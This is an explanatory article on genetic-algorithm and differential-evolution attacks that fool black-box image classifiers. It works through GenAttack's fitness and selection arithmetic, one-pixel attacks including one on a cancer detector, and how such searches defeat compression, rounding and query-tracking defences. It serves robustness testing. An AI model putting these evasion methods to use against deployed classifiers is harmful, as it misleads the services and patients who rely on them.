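# Genetic-algorithm attacks on black-box classifiers: how they work, how many queries they need, and why they fail when only the label is returned

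## What the attacker can see, and the terms needed

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed list of classes. Classifiers built by machine learning can be very accurate on ordinary inputs but misclassify inputs that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the discovery of this weakness to a 1988 paper and to studies of spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups with finding, in 2013, an effective way to produce such inputs for neural networks.

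Unlike the 2013 method, a genetic-algorithm attack does not need access to the model's internals. It treats the classifier as a black box, sending it inputs and seeing only the answers. Over many rounds, it breeds altered inputs and keeps the ones whose answers look closest to an error. How well this works depends on how much information each answer contains.

### The altered picture and the attacker's goal

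An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The standard illustration is a photograph of a pig, shown with faint noise added in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018). A person still sees a pig, but the classifier labels it "airliner". Course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) put the classifier's confidence at 91% for "pig" before the change and 99% for "airliner" after it. On a scale from 0 to 1, *A Brief Introduction to Adversarial Examples* reports that no pixel value changed by more than 0.005, which is little more than one step on the 256-level scale of an 8-bit image.

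The noise is not random. Mądry and colleagues point out that random noise turns a picture into an adversarial example only a small fraction of the time, while noise in a calculated direction does so easily. They cite one measurement that found only about 50 independent directions in which a change fooled the network. An attacker who adds noise at random will therefore waste most of their effort, so they need feedback on which changes help.

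An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong class, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if it returns one class chosen in advance. If the target is "airliner" and the classifier labels the altered pig "wild boar", the targeted attack has failed, but the same picture would be a success for an untargeted attack. *Guessing Smart* (2018) notes that untargeted attacks can be easy when the classes are fine-grained, because turning an Egyptian cat into a Persian cat takes little change. Success rates for the two kinds of attack are therefore not comparable, and a tester should always check which one a paper reports.

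### How large a change counts as small

Without a limit the task is trivial, since the attacker could swap the pig for a photograph of an airliner. The *perturbation limit*, usually written ε, is the largest change allowed, and it means nothing until someone names the distance that measures it. Three distances are common:

- The **largest change to any pixel** (written L∞). Every pixel may move, but none by more than ε.
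- The **Euclidean distance** (L2). Square the change to each value, add up the squares and take the root. A few large changes can cost as much as many small ones.
- The **number of pixels changed** (L0), however far each one moves.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), supports all three, according to NIST.

Two alterations can be nearly the same size by Euclidean distance but very different by the largest change to any value or by the number of pixels changed. For example, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 0.005 changes all 50,176 pixels, with a largest change of 0.005 and a Euclidean distance of about 1.94. Turning a single black pixel white in the original picture changes one pixel, with a largest change of 1 and a Euclidean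 distance of about 1.73.

The largest-change limit has an argument behind it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reason that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a sensible classifier should not answer differently when every pixel has moved by less than that. Experiments usually allow more. On handwritten digits the same authors use a limit of 0.25, and they defend it on the ground that each pixel there means roughly "ink" or "no ink", so a human reads the altered digit without trouble. On photographs, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, use 0.05, ten times the change in the pig picture. They state the attacker's task formally: given an input x, a target class y_adv and a limit ε, find an input x_adv such that

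‖x_adv − x‖∞ < ε, and the classifier assigns x_adv to y_adv.

Choosing the limit is therefore a judgement about the data, and the three distances do not cover everything "slightly" might mean. Rotating the pig by a few degrees changes many pixel values, but the picture still shows the same pig. Mądry and colleagues list small rotations and shifts among the natural changes that these distances fail to capture.

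### Four levels of access

A *query* is one evaluation of the target model on one input. Attacks differ mainly in what they need to know about the model's response. The levels below run from the most information to the least.

**Gradients.** Someone who holds the model's parameters can calculate, for every pixel value, whether nudging it up or down makes the model's error larger. The calculation is the same one that trains the model, except that the parameters stay fixed and the picture changes. The simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, adds to the picture the pattern

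η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the cost used in training, θ stands for the parameters and y is the correct class. Every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down, in a single step. It is a fast method and not a thorough one, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* stresses; a refinement takes many smaller steps and does better. Access of this sort goes by the name "white-box", and everything below it is "black-box".

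**All confidence scores.** A *confidence score* is the probability that the model reports for a class. Here the attacker cannot see inside the model, but each query returns a score for every class. An attack that relies on these scores is a *score-based attack*.

**Scores for the top few classes.** Many commercial services return scores only for the highest-scoring classes. These scores may not be probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues describe a Google image-labelling service whose scores did not add up to one. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) consider access to only the top few scores the most likely situation when attacking a deployed service, but they found only one attack designed for it, by Ilyas and colleagues.

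**The top label alone.** The model returns one class name and no number. Suya and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition tool that returns only "match" or "no match". Some products withhold scores on purpose, which *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes to privacy rules and the limited resources of mobile devices. An attack that uses only the predicted class is a *label-only attack*; papers also call it "decision-based" or "hard-label". Ilyas and colleagues also use "label-only" for cases where the model returns a ranked list of several labels without scores. A ranked list holds more information than one label, since an attacker can see the target class move up the list.

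Weights & Biases' *An Introduction to Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* runs ResNet50, an image classifier, on a photograph of a pig (not the one in the airliner case). In PyTorch, ResNet models of this type return 1,000 scores per picture, one for each ImageNet class. At the four levels, an attacker would have the following.

| Access | What the attacker has for the same pig |
|---|---|
| Gradients | All 1,000 scores, and for each of the 150,528 colour values the direction that increases the error |
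| All scores | hog 0.99968, wild boar 0.00032, piggy bank 0.0000001, and 997 further scores that together come to less than a millionth |
| Top three scores | hog 0.99968, wild boar 0.00032, piggy bank 0.0000001 |
| Top label | hog |

Suppose the attacker makes a tiny change and the score for "wild boar" rises from 0.00032 to 0.0005. The model still answers "hog", but an attacker who can see the scores knows that the change helped and can build on it. An attacker who sees only the label, as in the bottom row of the table, sees no difference.

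The label also doesn't show how confident the model was, so an attacker who sees only labels can't distinguish a near-certain answer from a less certain one. In CMKL University's tutorial *Deep Residual Network (ResNet)*, a model of the same family classifies a photograph of a dog as "Samoyed" with probability 0.885, with 0.046 for "Arctic fox" and 0.044 for "white wolf". Rival classes receive more than a tenth of the probability for the dog, compared with about three parts in ten thousand for the pig.

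### What a genetic algorithm is

A genetic algorithm works like a cook trying to copy a restaurant's sauce with help from a friend who remembers the original. She makes twenty versions with different amounts of salt, vinegar, sugar and pepper (the *population*). The friend tastes each one and marks it from 0 to 100 for likeness, and this mark is the recipe's *fitness*. Recipes with higher marks are more likely to become parents of the next batch (*selection*), so the cook doesn't need to know why a sauce tastes as it does. A new recipe takes its salt and vinegar from one parent and its sugar and pepper from another (*crossover*). The cook then changes an amount or two at random (*mutation*), so the batch can contain amounts that neither parent had. She also keeps the best recipe unchanged (the *elite*) so that it isn't lost. Each round of tasting and replacing is a *generation*, and she repeats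 it until a sauce is good enough or she gives up.

The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in general terms. Fitness guides the choice of parents, variation produces offspring, and fitness again determines which candidates survive. None of these steps needs a gradient, so the method suits a black box. In an attack on an image classifier, each candidate is a set of pixel changes, and evaluating its fitness takes a query to the classifier. GenAttack, for instance, calculates fitness from the confidence scores the classifier returns.

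### Why testers count queries

A genetic algorithm that tests twenty candidate images in each of a hundred generations makes about two thousand queries, and someone has to pay for them. Ilyas and colleagues quote a 2018 price from one image-recognition service of $2.40 per thousand predictions, after a free allowance of 2,500. At that rate, an attack on one picture that took a million queries would cost about $2,400, and a robustness test that ran the same attack on a thousand pictures would cost about $2.4 million. *Guessing Smart* warns that an attack with millions of queries may also take hours.

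Queries can also expose the attacker, because a service that receives thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account has good reason to investigate. Suya and colleagues say attackers limit their queries partly to avoid suspicion, as well as because of cost and the service's rate limits. But detection is not assured. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a defence that tracks past queries, detected none of their attacks.

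Some attackers face none of these constraints. Suya and colleagues mention one who has the model on their own hardware, sealed in an encrypted enclave, and can query it as often as they like. A tester who owns the model also avoids query fees, but the query count still matters because it can be used to estimate what an attack would cost an outsider.

The query budget also affects the main figure that papers report, the *attack success rate*. This is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack succeeds within its query and perturbation limits. Tightening either limit could lower the rate without any change in the model, so a percentage means little unless the limits are reported with it. For example, Ilyas and colleagues report 99.2% for an attack that estimates gradients from the full set of scores and is not a genetic algorithm. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet test pictures, with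 a randomly chosen target class for each, a maximum pixel change of 0.05 and a cap of one million queries. The median attack needed 11,550 queries.

Evaluations normally start from pictures that the model classifies correctly, as Suya and colleagues observe, because an untargeted attack on a picture it already gets wrong would succeed without changing the picture. A failed attack shows only that one search, with one budget, found no adversarial example, and one may still exist.

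### The question

A genetic algorithm doesn't need gradients, but it is less clear whether it needs confidence scores. It requires only a fitness function that ranks candidates, and confidence scores are the natural basis for one. If the model stops returning scores, a fitness function built from them can't be computed. When every candidate receives the same label, the label itself can't be used to rank them either.

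The survey by Suya and colleagues lists genetic algorithms among the attacks that use all the scores, but it lists evolution strategies, their close relatives, among the attacks that succeed from the label alone. A claim that the search fails without scores therefore has to be about a particular part of the method, not evolutionary search in general. Which part needs the scores, and what is left of the search without them?

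## Building the search when confidence scores are returned

Building a genetic algorithm is an easy way to find which part of it needs the confidence scores. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) is a good one to build because it is short and its source code is public. It is a targeted attack, with a target class t and a limit ε on the change to any one pixel value.

The code release, UCLA Networked & Embedded Systems Laboratory's *GenAttack* (2018), differs from the paper's description in several places. Most of these differences do little harm, but someone who implemented the crossover step from the paper alone would get it backwards.

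### The random start and the limit

Each candidate is a pattern of noise to add to the original picture, with one number for every colour value. Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier in these experiments, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a pattern has 268,203 numbers. The usual population is six patterns.

Each number has a small chance ρ, the mutation rate, of starting at a random value; otherwise it starts at zero. In the paper, the random value lies between −αε and αε, where α is a step size, but the released code draws it from the full range between −ε and ε. Alzantot, who maintains the code, suggests ρ = 0.005 for the basic version of the attack on large pictures. At that rate, about 1,340 of the 268,203 numbers are changed.

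The code then adds each pattern to the picture and clips the result. Any pixel value that has moved by more than ε goes back to that limit, and any value outside the valid range for a picture goes back to the nearest end of that range. The code then sends the clipped picture to the model, which uses one query. The stored pattern isn't clipped, so a number in it can drift past ε. If ε is 0.05 and the stored number has reached 0.08, the pixel value moves by only 0.05, and a later change of −0.02 to the stored number has no effect on the picture.

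Not every implementation enforces the limit. The genetic attack in MindArmour, a security toolkit (Huawei, 2019), keeps the starting noise within ε but afterwards clips only to the valid range of pixel values, so mutations can add up over the generations and push an image past the limit. Testers who use someone else's implementation should measure the final change before counting a success.

### The fitness formula

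Write f(x)_c for the score that the model gives to class c on input x. The released code calculates

fitness(x) = log f(x)_t − log Σ_{c≠t} f(x)_c,

the logarithm of the target's score minus the logarithm of all the other scores added together. When the scores add up to one, this is the log-odds of the target class. It is negative while the target has less than half the probability and rises towards zero as the target gains. The code adds 10⁻³⁰ to each quantity before taking the logarithm, so a score of exactly zero doesn't produce minus infinity.

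The raw target score f(x)_t would be a simpler choice. Alzantot and colleagues call it reasonable, but they say the logarithm helps with numerical stability, and they found it more efficient to reward a fall in the other classes' scores as well. If the scores add up to one, however, a rise in the target's score already lowers the sum of the others, so the formula ranks candidates in the same order as the raw score and picks the same elite.

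The formula does change the spacing between candidates' fitness values. Early in a targeted attack, the target's score may be 0.01 or far less, and an improvement from 0.010 to 0.020 is tiny on the raw scale. On the log scale, it counts for about as much as an improvement from 0.0010 to 0.0020, because both are doublings. This spacing matters because the next step of the algorithm uses the gaps in fitness to set each candidate's chance of breeding.

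Alzantot and colleagues also give a version of the formula that uses the largest rival score instead of the sum, which can change how candidates rank. Suppose two candidates both give the target 0.02, but the strongest rival scores 0.90 for the first and 0.50 for the second. The sum formula scores them equally. With the largest rival, their fitnesses are −3.81 and −3.22, so the second ranks higher. This is sensible, since its target score is closer to the strongest rival's.

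An untargeted attack needs a different fitness, because no single class has to win. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, use

−log p_c(x + δ) − λ‖δ‖²,

where p_c is the score of the correct class, δ is the noise and λ sets the penalty for large noise. (They write α for λ, but α is already GenAttack's step size.) A candidate does well if it makes the correct class less likely without using much noise.

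### One generation with six candidates

Suppose six candidates have come back from the model with target scores between 0.010 and 0.020. The code converts fitness into a chance of selection with a softmax:

chance of candidate i = exp(fitness_i / T) / Σ_j exp(fitness_j / T).

T is the *temperature*. A high temperature makes the candidates' chances more equal, and a low one concentrates them on the best candidate. The table first uses the code's default of 0.3, then the 0.1 that Alzantot suggests for small images. The last column keeps T at 0.3 but uses the raw target score as the fitness.

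| Candidate | Target score | Fitness (log-odds) | Chance at T = 0.3 | Chance at T = 0.1 | Chance with raw score, T = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | −4.60 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.012 | −4.41 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.166 |
| 3 | 0.015 | −4.18 | 0.19 | 0.050 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.011 | −4.50 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.020 | −3.89 | 0.50 | 0.930 | 0.170 |
| 6 | 0.013 | −4.33 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.166 |

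Candidate 5's target probability is only one percentage point higher than candidate 1's, but at T = 0.3 candidate 5 is ten times as likely to become a parent. Its target probability is still only 2%, so the model's top label would be the same for all six candidates, and without the scores they would tie.

With the raw score, selection at this temperature is nearly random. A much lower temperature would fix that for these six candidates, but it would be far too low later in the search, when the target scores differ by tenths. Using the logarithm allows one temperature to work for the whole search. Huawei's MindArmour doesn't use the logarithm. It subtracts the other scores from the target's score and keeps the default temperature of 0.3. For the same six candidates, its selection probabilities range from 0.163 to 0.174, so little except the elite guides the search in the early generations.

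Candidate 5 is the elite and goes into the next generation unchanged. Children fill the other five places. The code draws ten parents, two for each child, and can draw the same candidate any number of times. On average, five of the ten parents are candidate 5. In about a quarter of the pairs, both parents are candidate 5, so crossover returns a copy of it.

When a pair has two different parents, such as candidates 5 and 3, crossover goes through the noise pattern number by number and picks each number at random from one of them. In the released code, the odds are proportional to the parents' selection chances. Candidate 5 supplies each number with probability 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.19), or about 73%, and otherwise candidate 3 does.

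Mutation then gives each number in the child a chance ρ of moving by a random amount of up to αε in either direction. With Alzantot's settings for the basic attack on large pictures, α = 0.15 and ε = 0.05, the largest single move is 0.0075, just under two steps on the 8-bit scale. Most of these changes won't help, and the child may well score lower than both parents. But keeping the elite means the best fitness in the population can't fall, as long as the model always returns the same scores for the same picture.

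The new population goes through the same round until a candidate reaches the target class or the search runs out of generations. The printed algorithm checks only whether the elite has reached the target, while the released code stops if any candidate has. With the sum formula, these checks can disagree. A candidate with 0.40 for the target and 0.45 for its strongest rival has higher fitness than one with 0.35 for the target and no rival above 0.30, but only the second has succeeded. With the largest-rival formula, the checks always agree, because fitness is positive exactly when the target has the highest score.

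Choosing the elite, choosing the parents and mixing the parents' features all depend on fitness, which is computed from the confidence scores. The stopping test needs only the predicted label, and mutation and clipping need no output from the model.

### The crossover weight in print

The paper describes the crossover odds differently. The child takes each number from the first parent with probability

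fitness₁ / (fitness₁ + fitness₂).

This works if fitness is positive, but log-odds are negative while the target class has less than half the probability, and the attack ends once it has more than half. The version that compares the target with its largest rival is also negative until the target is the most probable class. The formula therefore divides one negative number by the sum of two negative numbers throughout the search.

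If two parents have fitnesses of −2 and −4, the better parent, at −2, gets a weight of −2 / (−2 − 4), or one third, and the worse parent supplies the other two thirds of the child. The damage is slight for candidates 5 and 3 in the table, where the better parent still supplies 48%, because their fitnesses of −3.89 and −4.18 are close together. The damage grows as the search nears the target. A parent at −0.1, almost at the target, would supply only 9% of the child if the other parent were at −1.

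The code from the UCLA Networked & Embedded Systems Laboratory doesn't have this fault because it uses the selection probabilities, which are always positive. MindArmour uses them too. The fault is probably an error in the write-up, so it is no reason to doubt the published results. But it is the first thing to check if an implementation of GenAttack based on the paper produces a weak attack. A robustness test that uses the printed weight could make a classifier look more robust than it is.

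Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *MoCo-EA* that this kind of crossover is a poor idea even with correct weights. An adversarial pattern works as a whole, they argue, and picking its numbers one by one from two parents breaks it up, so two strong parents can have a child that no longer fools the model. Their method draws a curve between the parents and uses the model's gradients to bend it towards higher error, so it needs white-box access and isn't a substitute for GenAttack.

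The objection applies only partly to GenAttack. Its parents are never successful adversarial examples, because the search stops at the first success. After a few generations in which one candidate fills half the parents' places, the six patterns will also share most of their numbers, so crossover has less to disrupt.

Kim and colleagues also ran a plain evolutionary attack for comparison, with a population of 30 and an even chance of taking each number from either parent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, it succeeded on 93.3% of pictures when no pixel value could move by more than 8/255, but on only 6.7% with a Euclidean limit of 0.5. The Euclidean limit is tighter for noise that covers the whole picture, because a change spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values can move each one by only about 0.009. But the gradient-assisted method succeeded on every picture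 under both limits, so the plain search had missed adversarial examples that existed.

### Two additions for large pictures

Alzantot and colleagues note that searching so many dimensions well would normally take a large population, but each extra member adds a query per generation. They tried different sizes on 20 pictures and chose six as a compromise. For ImageNet, they kept the population small and changed two other things to cope with the large search space.

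The first change is to define the noise on a smaller grid. Instead of 299 by 299 positions, the pattern has 96 by 96, which cuts the numbers to search from 268,203 to 27,648. Before each query the code enlarges the pattern to full size by bilinear resizing, which fills in the values between grid points by weighted averaging:

x_adv = S(e_adv) + x_orig,

where e_adv is the small pattern and S is the enlargement. One number on the grid now shifts a patch of neighbouring pixels, roughly three by three, so a single mutation has a better chance of moving the scores by a noticeable amount. Since a weighted average never exceeds the largest value that went into it, the enlargement doesn't push the noise past the limit.

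With the smaller grid, the search can no longer produce noise that alternates from one pixel to the next, so it would fail on a picture whose only nearby adversarial examples need such fine noise. Alzantot and colleagues also report a slightly larger Euclidean distance than with the gradient-estimating attack of Ilyas and colleagues, and attribute it mainly to the smaller grid.

The second addition makes the mutations smaller when the search gets stuck. Large and frequent mutations help at first, when almost any direction is worth trying. Later they are more likely to spoil a good pattern than to improve it. So the mutation rate and the step size both shrink each time the search stalls:

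ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ)

α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ)

Here n is the number of stalls so far. The paper defines a stall as 100 consecutive generations without improvement in the elite's fitness. At the start, half the numbers in a child mutate, each by up to 0.4ε. The step size reaches its minimum of 0.15 after ten stalls, and the mutation rate reaches 0.1 after sixteen. With ε = 0.05, the largest single mutation falls from 0.02 to 0.0075.

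The released code does this a little differently. It mutates every number in every child during the first ten generations. It also measures progress by the highest margin among the candidates instead of by fitness, where a candidate's margin is the target's score minus the model's highest score. The code counts a stall after 300 generations without progress when this margin is −0.40 or lower, and after 100 when it is higher. The six candidates in the table would probably fall under the longer limit. If the correct class had 0.90, for example, the best margin would be −0.88.

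Alzantot and colleagues found that the shrinking rate did better than the fixed rates they tried. The effect of each addition on its own is harder to isolate. In one of their examples, the basic attack took 74,171 queries to get a picture of a squirrel classified as a "parking meter", and the attack with both additions took 11,696, but the two runs differ in grid size, mutation rate and step size at once.

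### Why missing or misleading gradients don't stop the search

Some defences make the model's gradients useless to an attacker without making the model any more accurate on altered pictures. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

The simplest case is rounding, which Kim and colleagues tested by rounding every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before classification. Pixels at 0.49 and 0.491 both become 0.4, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. But a pixel at 0.51 becomes 0.6, so moving a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the classifier's input by 0.2. A gradient attack can't detect this jump. A genetic algorithm makes finite changes to many pixels at once, and some of them will cross a rounding threshold. When they do, the scores change, and the algorithm can rank the results by fitness as usual.

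In that test, projected gradient descent, the standard many-step gradient attack, succeeded on 13.5% of 7,510 CIFAR-10 pictures, and MoCo-EA succeeded on 53.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute MoCo-EA's higher success rate to its population, which doesn't depend on a single gradient path. This result supports GenAttack only indirectly, because MoCo-EA uses gradients in its crossover and the comparison didn't include a plain genetic algorithm.

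Alzantot and colleagues ran GenAttack against two defences that process the picture in ways that have no useful gradient. One removes three bits of colour depth, and the other compresses the picture as a JPEG at quality 75. On ImageNet, the attack reached its target on 95% of pictures against the first and 89% against the second. But against JPEG compression it could change each pixel value by up to 0.15, three times the 0.05 limit used for colour depth.

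For comparison, ZOO succeeded 8% of the time against rounding and 0% against compression. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one input value at a time by a small amount and comparing the confidence scores. It had the same access to those scores as GenAttack, so access can't explain the difference. Rounding and compression tend to erase such small changes.

A defence can also make the scores themselves unreliable. Total variance minimisation drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest, so the same input gets a different score each time. One query is then a poor measure of fitness, and a candidate can become the elite by luck. Alzantot and colleagues replaced the fitness with its average over the defence's random choices r,

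fitness(x) = E_r [ log f(x, r)_t − log max_{c≠t} f(x, r)_c ],

and estimated the average from 32 queries per candidate. They counted a success only when the model returned the target class three times running. On CIFAR-10, again with a limit of 0.15, the attack succeeded on 70% of pictures. The defence was expensive for its owner as well: without retraining, the classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 80% to 40%.

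This doesn't make genetic algorithms stronger than gradient attacks in general. An attacker with white-box access can replace the rounding step with a function that has a gradient, and Alzantot and colleagues acknowledge that gradient attacks then succeed at a high rate. GenAttack's advantage is that it doesn't need this replacement, which a black-box attacker couldn't make anyway.

Even when gradients don't vanish, an attack that follows the steepest direction from one starting point may end at a local optimum, a pattern that no small change improves but that still doesn't fool the model. GenAttack suggests that a population should cope better because it follows several patterns at once.

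Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the problem has many such local optima. They ran a simple local search up to 1,000 times on each picture, with a different random seed each time, and the runs ended at different noise patterns of different quality. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their search stops raising pixels as soon as the label changes and then trims the changes one by one. Runs that raised different pixels would end at different places on the decision boundary even if it were perfectly flat.

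Their comparison of seven optimisers, all with default settings, is more useful. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.2 and a light penalty on the size of the noise, the genetic algorithm had the highest success rate, 97.4%, and the runner-up reached 89.6%. With the heaviest penalty, the genetic algorithm dropped to 63.6%, behind five of the other six. With no penalty it reached 57.1%, but every success came at the first count, which means the random starting noise had already fooled the model and the search added nothing.

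Zarzecki and Arabas also used a population of 500, which can hold many unrelated patterns. GenAttack has only six candidates, and half of their parents may be the same individual, so they soon become closely related. This gives the search much less protection against getting stuck, and when it does, it has to rely on mutation to escape.

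## Adapting the search to few pixels, to words and to other inputs

GenAttack spreads a small change over the whole picture. Testing whether one altered pixel or a few swapped words can fool a classifier requires a different encoding for candidates, a different rule for which changes are valid, and often a different fitness function.

### One pixel, any colour

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) represent each candidate as five numbers: the two coordinates of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. They put no limit on how much the pixel's colour can change.

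The search method is differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm that builds new candidates from the differences between old ones. For each child, the algorithm picks three members of the population at random and calculates

child = x₁ + F(x₂ − x₃), with F = 0.5.

If their pixels are in columns 10, 20 and 14, the child's pixel is in column 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. The other four numbers follow the same rule. While the candidates are scattered, the differences are large, so the children land far apart. The steps shrink as the candidates gather around a promising pixel, without a schedule like GenAttack's.

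The paper has a plus sign where differential evolution has a minus sign. This is probably a misprint, because with a plus sign, three candidates in column 20 would produce a child in column 40, outside a picture 32 pixels wide.

Each child competes only with the candidate that holds the same place in the population, and the fitter of the two survives. One strong candidate therefore can't take over the population as quickly as it can in GenAttack. Selection depends only on which of the two is fitter, not on the size of the gap, so the fitness needs no logarithm. On CIFAR-10 the fitness is the target class's score, while on ImageNet it is the correct class's score, which the search tries to lower.

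The population is 400 and the limit is 100 generations, so a run that never succeeds takes about 40,000 queries. Su and colleagues report these results:

| Classifier | Pictures | Untargeted success | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 500 from Kaggle's CIFAR-10 | 68.71% | 16,000 |
| Network in Network | 500 from Kaggle's CIFAR-10 | 72.85% | 12,400 |
| VGG16 | 500 from Kaggle's CIFAR-10 | 63.53% | 20,000 |
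| AlexNet | 150 from ImageNet | 16.04% | 25,600 |

For the first three rows, they attacked each picture nine times, once for each wrong class, and counted a success if any attack worked. A single targeted attack worked only 17% to 23% of the time, so an untargeted success could take several runs.

Kaggle's version of CIFAR-10 also contains rotated, blurred and otherwise damaged pictures, and the sample included some that the networks already misclassified. On original CIFAR-10 pictures that the networks classified correctly, the untargeted success rates were 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. These rates are a better measure of how often changing one pixel fools a classifier that is working normally. They come from a single untargeted search per picture, but counting successes over nine targeted attacks, as before, gave similar rates.

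Evolution may also contribute less to the success rates than the first table suggests. Changing random pixels to random colours fooled the three networks on 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% of the Kaggle pictures. The fairness of this comparison depends on the budget, which the paper gives both as 100 tries per picture and as 80,000 evaluations.

Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, reran the ImageNet attack on 1,000 pictures and got a similar success rate, 15.4%. Their successful runs averaged 3,871 queries, far below the original 25,600, but the average including failures was 34,420.

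They also point out that trying every option can work better than a clever search here. If each colour channel may only go to its minimum or maximum, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 401,408 possible one-pixel changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 8,192, which is fewer than the averages in the table, and a single pass through them tests all nine wrong classes. This exhaustive search would miss any attack that needs an intermediate colour.

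In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) attacked a breast cancer detector that returns one score, its confidence that a tissue image shows mitosis (cell division). When they tried to hide mitosis, the search settled on an extreme colour, pure yellow (red and green at their maximum, blue at zero), in 2,214 attacks.

Korpihalkola and colleagues report that 91% of their attacks to make mitosis look like normal tissue brought the score below 0.5, but the rate falls to 64% of all 5,343 images when the 1,594 runs that stopped after the first generation are included. For attacks to make normal tissue look like mitosis, they report a rate of 84% of 205. Another 80,520 runs had stopped at the start, so the attack worked on about 0.2% of the images. A confidence score can guide the search only if some of the allowed changes affect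 it. In those runs, the starting candidates all received almost the same score, which made the software stop. The researchers tried a stricter stopping rule, but it didn't help.

Allowing more pixels makes the attack easier, and each extra pixel adds five numbers to a candidate. Going from one pixel to three raised the untargeted success rate against the all-convolutional network on Kaggle's pictures from 68.71% to 86.53%. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution (2018)* develops a version for several pixels and argues that it needs no extra access to the picture, since even a one-pixel search has to consider every position. It also criticises the original fitness function for ignoring how much the pixel changes.

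### Adding altered pixels one at a time

EvoBA, an untargeted attack, keeps only one parent picture. In each generation, it picks a pixel at random and makes several copies of the parent, each with a different random colour at that pixel. There is no elite, so the copy with the lowest score for the correct class becomes the next parent even if the old parent had a lower score.

Each generation alters at most one more pixel, so limiting the number of altered pixels also limits the number of generations. With more copies per generation, the attack makes more queries but usually finds a better colour, so it needs to alter fewer pixels. When *EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) increased the copies from 10 to 40 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average number of queries rose from 301 to 894 and the average number of altered pixels fell from 29 to 22.

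EvoBA's fitness is one minus the correct class's score. Until the attack succeeds, the correct class is also the top class, so EvoBA would work on a service that returns only the top label and its score.

Ilie and colleagues compare it with two other score-based attacks. SimBA goes through the pixels, or through wave-like patterns, in random order and keeps each fixed-size change that lowers the correct class's score. AutoZOOM estimates gradients on a reduced version of the picture. The table gives success rates and average queries. Where SimBA has two published averages, the table uses the better one.

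| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoBA | 100%, 301 | 100%, 179 | 100%, 1,242 |
| SimBA, rerun for the comparison | 56%, 197 | 100%, 207 | not run |
| SimBA, published | none | 100%, 322 | 97.8%, 1,283 |
| AutoZOOM, published | 100%, 99 | 100%, 86 | 100%, 1,695 |

They call EvoBA more query-efficient than both. The evidence that it is more efficient than SimBA is reasonable. On CIFAR-10, where both attacks were run on the same model, EvoBA used slightly fewer queries and changed about 18 colour values, or six pixels, compared with SimBA's 99 values. On MNIST, SimBA's average query count is lower only because it leaves out the 44% of pictures on which SimBA failed. On a matching share of its own pictures, the easiest 56%, EvoBA took 193 queries.

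The claim holds against AutoZOOM only on ImageNet. AutoZOOM needed less than half as many queries as EvoBA on CIFAR-10 and about a third as many on MNIST. AutoZOOM's figures come from different target models, so we can't tell from any of these comparisons which attack is better. EvoBA's ImageNet result also comes from only 50 images.

### Making the change smaller after the first success

POBA-GA evolves noise patterns over the whole picture, as GenAttack does, but Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, include the size of the change in the fitness. Write p₀ for the correct class's score and p₁ for the highest score among the wrong classes. The fitness is

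p₁ − p₀ while the model still gives the correct label, and

p₁ − p₀ − αZ / Z_max once it gives a wrong one.

Z measures the size of the noise, Z_max is the largest Z in the population when the attack first succeeds, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Z is the sum of an S-shaped function of each pixel's change, so barely visible changes add very little to it, and past a certain point a larger change adds hardly any more. The search is meant to find a wrong label first, regardless of how large the noise is, and then reduce the noise.

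The formulas as printed can rank a successful candidate below a failed one. Chen and colleagues set α to 3, so a successful candidate with the largest noise has a fitness of at most 1 − 3 = −2, while a failed candidate's fitness can't fall below −1. Since the algorithm keeps the fittest parents and children, it could discard its first success. Ranking every success above every failure would fix this.

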